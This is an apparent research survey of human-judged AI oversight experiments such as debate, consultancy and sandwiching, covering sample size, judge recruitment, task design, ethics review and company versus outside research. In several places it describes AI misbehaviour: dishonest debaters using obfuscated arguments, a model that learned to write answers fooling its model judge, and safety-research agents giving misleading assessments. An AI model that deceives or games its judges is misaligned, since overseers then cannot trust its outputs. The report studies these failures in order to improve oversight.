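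Calculating a sample size in advance helps only if the assumed effect is realistic. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people, 20 for each combination of five procedures and two prior beliefs. They assumed a medium effect by psychologists' convention. In a comparison of two groups on a question like theirs, that would be a gap of about 25 percentage points, far larger than debate studies have usually found. They ended up with 507 people, but divided them among the five procedures.

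Researchers can get more information from each participant by asking the same question before and after a debate. A quarter of the people in Carro and colleagues' main debate group changed their answer. At that rate, about 190 people would be enough to detect a ten-point gain, instead of 780 in separate groups. But with this design, researchers can't tell whether debate works better than another procedure, or whether people would have improved just by answering twice.

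Recchia and colleagues reduced the role of luck by giving each participant 48 questions. Scores varied so little from person to person that the researchers could have detected a gain as small as about three points, instead of the eight they had planned for.

### Why four stories can limit a study more than 400 people

More judges can't make up for too few questions. Some debates are easier to judge than others, and the average over four of them may be far from the average over all debates of that kind. The standard error of an accuracy figure depends on both numbers:

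standard error = √(*σ*²/*k* + *v*/*n*)

Here *k* is the number of questions, *n* the number of verdicts, *σ* the spread in accuracy between questions, and *v* the remaining variance of a single verdict. Suppose accuracy averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points between questions, and each judge gives one verdict.

| Questions | Judges | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 10.3 points |
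| 4 | 4,000 | 10.0 points |
| 40 | 400 | 3.9 points |
| 400 | 400 | 2.5 points |

Using ten times as many questions cuts the error here by more than half, while using ten times as many judges makes almost no difference. In practice, too, differences between questions can be larger than differences between people. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, confidence in the right answer varied about three times as much between questions as between participants, on the log-odds scale.

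Liu and colleagues at Brown used four detective stories. They applied rhetorical tricks to both sides of each story, which largely removes differences in difficulty from their estimate, but not differences in how well the tricks work on each story. Their 95% interval for the average shift in votes, 2.9 to 14.2 points, accounts for chance in which participants were selected but not in which stories were. If the effect varied between stories with a standard deviation of ten points, the interval would widen to about −3 to 20 points, and the researchers could no longer rule out that the tricks have no effect, on average, on stories like these.

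Each story took considerable work to prepare. The researchers split it into numbered sentences, listed reasons for and against each suspect's guilt, and built 17 debates from it. One debate had no tricks, and each of the four tricks appeared in four of the others. A study of a single trick would need only three debates per story, one without the trick, one where the first side uses it, and one where the other side does. The 68 debates could then have covered 22 stories instead of four.

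Carro and colleagues drew their 100 questions from only ten topics. A judge who remembers that Concorde carried passengers has a clue to several questions about supersonic aircraft, so the ten questions on that topic provide less information than ten unrelated ones. To allow for this, the researchers treated each topic as a cluster when estimating how accurately people answered a related question after a debate, which gave an interval of 49% to 67%. That is about as wide as it would be if all 89 answers were independent, so differences between topics may have mattered little, though ten topics are too few to be sure.

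### Could these experiments have detected obfuscated arguments?

Irving wrote in an online discussion that scalable oversight experiments after OpenAI's had been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscated arguments. He thought this had left too little detailed experimental work on the problem.

Sample size is part of the explanation. Suppose judges are normally right in 84% of debates, but in 5% of debates the dishonest side finds an obfuscated argument that always wins. Overall accuracy then falls to about 80%. Detecting that drop would take about 1,300 debates with the tactic available and another 1,300 without it.

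Even a much larger version of the later studies might not find the problem, because it has little chance to arise in their tasks. At NYU, the answer was in a short story, and a verified quotation could often settle the dispute. In the science debates, each side had 300 words. By contrast, the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out needed well over 30 steps. Debaters also need the time and motivation to search for such a tactic, and the people in OpenAI's experiments were trying to break the rules.

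In the same discussion, Beth Barnes proposed holding oversight procedures to a high standard instead of testing whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Well-trained judges would study each debate closely, and researchers would check whether the judges almost always reached the right answer. Detecting a small margin takes many trials, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed that a high standard had set Barnes's experiments apart from some of the later ones.

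Researchers need fewer debates to test whether a procedure meets a high standard. Getting 29 independent debates right in a row would be good evidence that judges using the procedure are right more than 90% of the time, because judges who were right only 90% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of doing it. If researchers allow one mistake, they need 46 debates. But a high score could also come from easy questions or weak liars, so researchers would still have to show that the same kind of judge fails without the procedure. They would also need varied questions, since 29 correct verdicts about only four stories would be little evidence of how judges would do on a fifth.

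### Who the judges are and what they can be asked to do

Most recent studies recruit judges online. Carro and colleagues required Prolific participants to have English as their first language and a 95% approval rating, while Liu and colleagues required fluent English and a 100% rating. These ratings help exclude careless workers but don't measure skill at judging arguments. Recchia and colleagues chose freelancers who had already completed a short version of the task, but three of the first 70 still dropped out.

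Non-experts are suitable judges in a sandwiching study. But the people overseeing an AI system that does scientific research would probably be scientists and engineers, who may make different mistakes than online volunteers do.

Human uplift trials, which measure how much access to an AI system improves people's performance, face a similar difficulty. They usually give access to a randomly chosen group and compare it with a group that has none. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run such trials. One had recruited law students for a study of legal work because practising lawyers cost too much. The median trial had 110 participants, and only three of the 16 trials discussed had more than 1,000.

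Remote participants may also consult a chatbot. Recchia and colleagues told theirs not to use generative AI during their research, but such a rule is hard to enforce in someone's home. If a judge pastes the debate into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the researchers unknowingly record a model's judgment instead of a human's. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested restricted laptops, and an amnesty after the study for participants who admit to breaking the rules. Researchers could then exclude their data.

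To hold participants' attention, Carro and colleagues limited each debater's turn to 100 words and each message in the discussions with AI models to 50. Liu and colleagues expected the whole session, including a questionnaire and a practice round, to take 15 minutes. By contrast, the system in AISI's safety-case sketch might work for 12 hours and produce something like a research paper. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of 33 guidelines for trials with human participants, lists short artificial tasks among the reasons a result may not apply to real work.

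Writing debates in advance makes a study easier to control, because several people can judge the same text and researchers can check its quality first. Liu and colleagues, for instance, had a language model assess every debate against a scoring guide for school-style debating, and regenerated those that failed. But judges can't ask questions and, as in the Brown study, debaters may be unable to respond to an opponent's tricks.

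### Models that argue badly for falsehoods or go out of date

AI companies train models to be truthful, which makes them poor stand-ins for a deceptive system. This was one reason NYU abandoned its code debates. Carro and colleagues worried that two truthful debaters would drift towards the same position and express it in different words, so they made each debater argue from a general belief. This rule also prevented more flexible lies.

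Models also change faster than researchers can finish a trial with people. The version of GPT-4 in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment was nearly three years old when their conference paper appeared. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, published lessons from a trial by another organisation, Active Site. In that trial, 153 beginners attempted laboratory biology over eight weeks, some with AI and some with only the internet. Four new frontier models came out during the trial.

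One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If this happens during an experiment, later participants receive a different treatment from earlier ones. Another interviewee pointed out that when reviewers ask for results with a different model, researchers have to recruit new people for the trial, whereas they could just rerun a benchmark.

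A study that used an old model can still be useful. Irving and Askell argued that lessons about human judges would last because people wouldn't change. Recchia and colleagues' finding that people grew more confident in wrong answers, for example, may well hold for newer models. Results that depend on the model's own behaviour, such as how often it contradicts itself, are less likely to last.

### Why good tasks are hard to find

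An ideal question would be too hard for the judges, have an answer the experimenters know for certain, and resemble the work that AI systems do in 2026. Meeting all three conditions is difficult. If the experimenters have a reliable answer, somebody has usually been able to check it already. If the answer is public, judges may find it online and models may have learned it in training. Recchia and colleagues had to rewrite existing law and surgery questions so that participants couldn't find the answers by searching for the wording.

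Hiding a story from the judge avoids these problems but creates only a small gap in knowledge. The judge could catch up with the debaters by reading the story, which takes roughly 20 minutes if it is 5,000 words long. Each debate also reveals part of the story, so researchers need a new one for every trial with the same judge.

Specialist subjects provide a larger gap, but someone has to write and check the questions. Recchia and colleagues had an expert write all the Lojban questions from scratch. Questions on a specialist subject also don't necessarily require difficult reasoning. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard because the facts were unfamiliar, and didn't require many steps of reasoning or work over a long period.

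Liu and colleagues mention a more realistic kind of problem, judging a scientific explanation or a new hypothesis, which often takes more than checking a final answer. New work also has no answer key when it appears. One example is OpenAI's September 2026 report that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Researchers could hold a debate about whether such a result is correct, wait for specialists to finish checking it, and then score the judges. But they might have to wait months, and would probably get only a few questions this way.

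Experimenters could also ask whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and show the proof only to the debaters. The experimenters can look up the answer, but the debaters have to argue about what a natural proof would look like, which is closer to the judgement that research requires. A dishonest debater could describe a different valid proof, so the judge couldn't find the right answer just by spotting a mathematical error.

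### Ethics boards treat similar studies differently

Ethics boards treated two similar studies differently. The University of Buenos Aires ethics committee approved Carro and colleagues' experiments. Brown's ethics board decided that Liu and colleagues' study was not formally human-subjects research, so it didn't review it, although the participants gave informed consent. Both teams recruited people through Prolific to read AI-written debates and choose an answer.

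The Brown decision is surprising because the study measured how people respond to manipulation, but the risk was low, since participants only read fictional detective stories. The conference version of Recchia and colleagues' paper reports written consent but doesn't mention an ethics board.

Formal review takes time. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), getting approval for a study with people, running it and interpreting the results can take weeks to months. METR also lists ethics approval among the reasons Active Site's trial was slow to set up. If several universities ran the same experiment, each might have to satisfy its own review board, and the boards might disagree about whether the work needed approval.

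More realistic oversight experiments may deserve closer review than the detective stories received. In the science study, 18 of the 80 people who questioned a consultant switched from a right answer to a wrong one. A false belief about supersonic aircraft is unlikely to hurt anyone, but one about a medicine could. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving participants the right answers afterwards. If they trained a model to exploit particular judges' weaknesses, a review board would have more reason to ask what participants had agreed to and what would happen to the model.

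### What could make small studies more useful?

Several teams already preregister their studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the results. Recchia and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses, and Liu and colleagues published both their plan and their departures from it. Preregistration makes it harder to test many comparisons and emphasise the one that came out well, though it doesn't make a sample larger.

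*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. The main result at NYU (p = 0.04) and the gain after the science debates (p = 0.028) would not meet it. The combined effect of the tricks at Brown (p = 0.002) and Khan and colleagues' result for judges who read transcripts (p = 0.001) would. With this threshold, detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 650 judges per group instead of 390. The stricter threshold wouldn't solve the problem of too few questions, since the Brown result would pass even though it comes from only four stories.

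Researchers can at least make a weak study easier to interpret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological risks, recommends that reports of uplift trials state what the trial did and didn't have enough statistical power to detect. METR also recommends collecting predictions beforehand. Most of the experts and forecasters in Active Site's trial had expected AI to help the beginners more than it did, and comparing their predictions with the result showed how far people should change their minds. An oversight team could ask researchers to predict judges' accuracy before an experiment starts.

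A shared pool of participants would save each team from recruiting and training its own. METR argues that once a trial has recruited its participants, adding another AI model is straightforward. Judges have already moved between projects on a small scale. NYU's code pilots used five who had worked for Khan and colleagues. But experienced judges may behave differently from new ones, so whoever runs a shared pool would need to record what each member had already judged.

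The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed shared libraries of tasks that several organisations could contribute to. If groups also agreed on a procedure and a baseline, they could combine their results. Seven trials of the median size in that survey would together have 770 participants, almost enough to tell 50% from 60%. Liu and colleagues have published their data, as have Carro and colleagues, and researchers have in effect used QuALITY's stories as a shared library for years.

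The same history shows that relying on one library is risky. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael warned that NYU's positive result came from a single domain. Models may also learn published questions during training, so contributors would need to keep some tasks private and add new ones.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also wanted AI companies to keep model versions fixed and available throughout a study. Debates written in advance are a partial substitute. Liu and colleagues released all 68 of theirs because a model wouldn't produce exactly the same text again. Other researchers can show these debates to new judges even after the model is no longer available.

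Saved debates would also help with repeated trials. METR suggests running large uplift trials about twice a year, or one continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear. In an oversight version, researchers would keep the questions and baselines the same and change the debaters. Judges might change too, as people get more used to AI systems. If each round included some debates from the previous one, researchers could tell whether a change in accuracy came from the new debaters or from the judges.

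## How does this output compare with the companies' earlier work?

Outside groups have published more human-judged oversight experiments than the AI companies, but how many more depends on who gets credit for joint papers. In the table below, each paper, or series of posts about one research programme, counts as one study, however many experiments it contains. OpenAI's two reports on debates between people therefore count as one study, as does Modulo's paper, which contains two experiments. The table leaves out studies with model judges, AISI's persuasion study, and NYU's code debates, which the team abandoned after two pilots.

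The companies' five studies are OpenAI's debates, its 2022 and 2024 work on AI critics, Anthropic's sandwiching study and Google DeepMind's study of fact-checkers. Joint papers count under their first author's institution. NYU's 2023 debate study and the 2024 study led by Akbir Khan therefore count as outside work, although both had co-authors at Anthropic.

The largest outside study also has a company connection. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 people, collected as part of Rishub Jain's project on combining human and AI verdicts. According to a profile on Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, Jain is a Google DeepMind engineer and the project received the extra $30,000 he had asked for. But he ran the project outside the company, and the paper doesn't list the company as a funder.

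| | AI companies | Outside groups |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2019–2025 | 2022–2026 |
| Studies | 5 | 9 |
| Number of judges | 10 at Anthropic, 475 in Google DeepMind's first round | 16 to 507 per study, about 1,900 in all |
| Who judged | Staff, contractors and online raters | Students, researchers, freelancers and online participants |
| Main comparisons | People alone, AI alone; a 90% target in OpenAI's debates | People alone, AI alone, consultancy, debates without tricks |
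| Preregistered | None known | At least 2 |
| Peer-reviewed | At least 1 | At least 4 |
| Data shared | Anthropic's transcripts, with Modulo | Public for at least 2 studies |

Counting the two joint papers as company work would give each side seven studies. Samuel Bowman also worked on both of NYU's 2022 studies and led Anthropic's sandwiching study that year. Counting everything he worked on as company work would give the companies nine studies and the outside groups five. The two joint papers also contain some of the strongest evidence that debate helps human judges, so the outside groups' case for debate looks weaker without them.

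Three of the nine studies run outside the companies appeared in October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check or use them.

### Did the companies have better conditions?

Companies can use models they haven't released, but this made little difference to the human studies. The debaters in OpenAI's 2019 experiments were people, and Google DeepMind's raters checked sentences from a model already in public use. However, Google DeepMind had a realistic sample of Gemini's answers to users and could train its own fact-checking assistant. Jain and colleagues trained the assistant to split a sentence into separate claims, search for evidence about each one and select useful quotations.

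Most frontier developers don't let outside researchers see their models' internal workings. Shi and colleagues tried to use this kind of information to estimate when a model was likely to be wrong, so they had to run that part of the study on Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model.

A company could also train a model to mislead human judges, which the NYU team thought might make its unsuccessful code debates work. The companies may have been able to run this much harder test of human judgement, but nothing published suggests that they did so in any of their five studies.

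OpenAI's debates benefited from people who knew the rules well and kept looking for ways to win dishonestly. The other companies relied less on experts. Google DeepMind, for example, screened its online raters for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. NYU's 2023 debaters were closer to long-term experts.

Google DeepMind returned to the same pool of raters several times, which let it measure the effect of practice. Carro et al. and Liu et al. gave each person only one debate, so they couldn't measure this.

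The companies' greatest advantage is that they can use what they learn to train models. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the experiments had shown debate can help a supervisor choose the right answer more often, but the goal is to train models that give right answers more often. Training such models is harder. For example, if both answers are wrong, it is unclear which one a judge should reward to improve the model.

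Unlike university groups, the companies had the opportunity to use the results of their human studies in training. There is little public evidence that they did so, but a company may have used the results in ways it hasn't published.

### Are the outside studies larger and more open?

The outside studies are large compared with Anthropic's, but not with Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's first round had 475 people, more than the number of judges in any outside study except that of Carro and colleagues, who report 507. That round produced about 10,500 usable ratings (5.5 for each of 1,918 sentences), while NYU's 2023 study, UCLA's and Brown's each had fewer than 1,000 verdicts. The clearest exception is the study by Shi and colleagues, which collected more than three times as many judgements as Google DeepMind's first round.

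The outside groups differ in how much of their data they share. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* comes with public data and code, and Liu and colleagues released their debates and results. Shi and colleagues published the code for their rating platform but withheld the ratings and the code for combining human and AI verdicts. They say this protects the raters' anonymity.

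The team had no ethics review or explicit consent procedure, and didn't tell participants how it would use their data. It also stored participants' Prolific identifiers alongside their ratings. The team acknowledges these failings in the paper. These failings make the data harder to release later, because the team never told participants that other researchers might use it. Anthropic, by contrast, shared its 2022 transcripts, which Modulo needed to reanalyse the study.

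Outside groups have a good record of publishing disappointing results, as NYU did twice in 2022 and Modulo did later. But the most serious evidence against debate came from OpenAI's work on obfuscated arguments. Nobody outside the companies knows how many studies the companies left unpublished, and outside groups may have unpublished failures too. Preregistration can leave a public record of a study that is never published, but only two of the nine outside studies are known to have used it.

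Because they are independent, outside groups have also been able to study questions that the companies' published studies didn't address. UCLA tested judges with strong opinions, Carro and colleagues tested group discussion, and Brown tested rhetorical tricks.

Groups independent of AI companies aren't necessarily neutral. Sampura Research, the nonprofit Jain co-founded, exists to combine human and AI judgement, and Coefficient Giving has granted or pledged it about $11 million, many times what Modulo received. Its staff therefore have reason to hope that people still add something. Shi and colleagues, several of whom work there, call the combination a feasible target even though their own methods didn't achieve it. But they report this failure prominently, and Sampura's founders have said that AI alone may prove to be the best judge.

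### Do companies use what outside groups find?

Google DeepMind's research papers contain the clearest evidence that outside experiments influence the companies' work. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used NYU's consultancy baseline and, wherever possible, based their instructions to the models on Khan and colleagues' study. They also left out debates in which the judge asks questions, because Khan and colleagues had found that questions didn't make human or model judges more accurate. However, Khan and colleagues' paper had Anthropic co-authors, and the DeepMind experiment had no human judges.

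Later papers used the outside research mostly as background. Jain and colleagues cited NYU's debate studies as evidence that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. They also argued that oversight research needs more help from people who study how humans use computers. In their own experiments, they studied how to choose which facts a person should check and what help to show, and didn't include a debate.

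When Kenton and colleagues trained models through debate in 2026, they again described NYU's human studies, but they used a critic instead of debaters with assigned answers. Their review of earlier debate evaluations includes recent work by Palaestra Research, an outside group that uses model judges, but not the UCLA or Modulo experiments. Companies may find research on model judges easier to use because it resembles their own experiments.

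Papers like these are still weak evidence of what companies do with the models they release. Stronger evidence would come from the system cards companies publish, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests, and from their safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. It is unclear whether any of these documents from 2025 or 2026 relies on outside experiments with human judges.

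Companies have hired people who did this research. Bowman and Ethan Perez went from NYU to Anthropic. Michael says on his personal site that he works on AI safety and evaluation at Meta, after heading a safety lab at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. He still lists debate among his interests and says he has tested it with people. Hiring him gives Meta access to what he learned, but it doesn't show that the company uses debate or plans more human experiments.

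People have also moved from the companies to outside groups. Geoffrey Irving, once at OpenAI, is now at AISI, and Jain left Google DeepMind for Sampura. No company is known to have commissioned an outside group to run a human-judged oversight experiment. OpenAI has contributed to the Alignment Project, and Anthropic gave model credits to Carro and colleagues, but this support for outside research doesn't mean the companies will act on the results.

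### Have outside groups replaced the companies' work?

Jain's project is the best evidence that work begun at the companies has continued outside them. Google DeepMind's rater study examined when to trust an AI fact-checker and when to ask a person. Shi and colleagues extended that question from one task to eight sets of questions, including whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe and whether a model is lying. Jain led both projects, continuing the work after leaving Google DeepMind. The participants again came from Prolific, and Sampura now has money to continue. Konstantinos Voudouris of AISI is one of the senior authors, so the government institute has also become involved in an experiment with human judges.

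Companies had published results on only a few of the questions Irving and Askell raised in 2019. Outside groups have since tested several more and repeated some experiments under new conditions. Debate beat consultancy by about ten points at NYU, in Khan and colleagues' study and at UCLA, with different debaters and judges each time, which is more reassuring than a single company study would have been.

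The opposing view is that outside groups have mostly run small versions of work the companies have stopped doing. NYU's series and Khan and colleagues' study all used the same collection of stories, and several later experiments had too few participants or questions to settle what they set out to test. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a long search for dishonest tactics using human debaters, or tested cross-examination with human judges. These were the most distinctive parts of OpenAI's programme, and an average score from hundreds of short debates can't replace them.

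No outside human study has attempted to reward a large model for winning debates, but Google DeepMind has done so with a model judge. Kenton and colleagues say training on AI feedback could become the dominant method, though they tested debate only on mathematics.

Outside groups have therefore replaced and extended much of the companies' work on how well people judge. They haven't replaced the search for tactics that defeat a procedure, and they can't use human judgements to train a frontier model without a company's cooperation. The outside research is a reasonable substitute if the original work was meant to understand human judges, but it can make training safer only if a developer uses the results.

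### Do studies of human judges still matter?

Model judges are cheaper and faster than people, and on many questions they are also more accurate. In the science debates, ordinary language models did far better than the human judges. Adding people to an AI system may also improve accuracy very little. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that combining human and AI judgements raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect way of choosing between them could have added at most 8.9 points.

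Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement, partly because they looked for tasks on which models did badly. Majority votes of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all the questions, the majority vote was right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

That figure may overstate how useful people are. On a two-option question, a coin toss is right half the time when the AI is wrong. If every question had two options, someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the coin would have scored about 83%. A person's answer is useful only if you can tell when to prefer it, and the researchers didn't find a reliable way to do that. They tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources. Even when they picked the method that did best on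 the test questions for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points worse than using whichever source was more accurate, the people or the AI.

People were worse at catching the AI's mistakes when it helped them. People working alone were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. When they saw Sonnet's three leading answers with a reason for each, they were right on 20.6%, even though the researchers showed the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence. When Google's Gemini instead split the task into parts and filled in most of them, accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to these conditions, so other differences between the groups may explain part of these drops.

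Some people draw the broader conclusion from results like these that developers need little human feedback, because a model can apply written principles and each generation of models can supervise the next. If people could check the first model, its good behaviour might carry through to later ones. A more radical suggestion is that a capable AI could predict what a committee of thoughtful people would decide, so the committee would not need to meet.

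Small failures add up in a chain of model overseers. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing on good behaviour, the chance that it survives ten generations is only about 60%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a study of four oversight games in which debate did better than the other methods at a given gap in ability, but every method failed more often as the supervised system grew stronger. Anthropic's sandwiching study offers little reassurance about the start of the chain, since its participants stayed well below expert accuracy and were often confident when wrong.

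Developers who predict a committee's decisions would also still need human studies, because they could trust the predictions only after comparing them with real committees' decisions, including on unfamiliar questions. When UCLA's researchers told GPT-4o to imitate particular people, it matched those people's verdicts only about two-thirds of the time.

Voudouris and colleagues argue that human judgement shapes AI systems even when a model gives the verdicts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that AI agents doing safety research could produce convincing but badly misleading assessments without intending to deceive. Much of that research has no clear standard of success, and people may judge it in systematically wrong ways. That possibility is a reason to study human judges, but it also casts doubt on using them as the final check.

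The case for model judges is therefore strongest on questions with known answers, where researchers can measure which judges are more accurate. Studying people is best justified where no such answers exist, as in much safety research and in decisions about values, but those subjects are also the hardest to study in a human-judged experiment. The reply justifies more research on human judgement, but not every study of people answering factual questions.

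When Google DeepMind trained a model without a critic, the model learned to write answers that fooled the model judge. In a useful follow-up experiment, the company could give an outside group a sample of those answers from different stages of training, along with critiques from the debate version. Mathematically trained people could then judge the answers with and without the critiques. If people also became less accurate as training went on, the model would have learned tricks that work on people as well as on the model judge. If they didn't, people would be catching mistakes that the model judge missed, which is the strongest reason to keep them involved.
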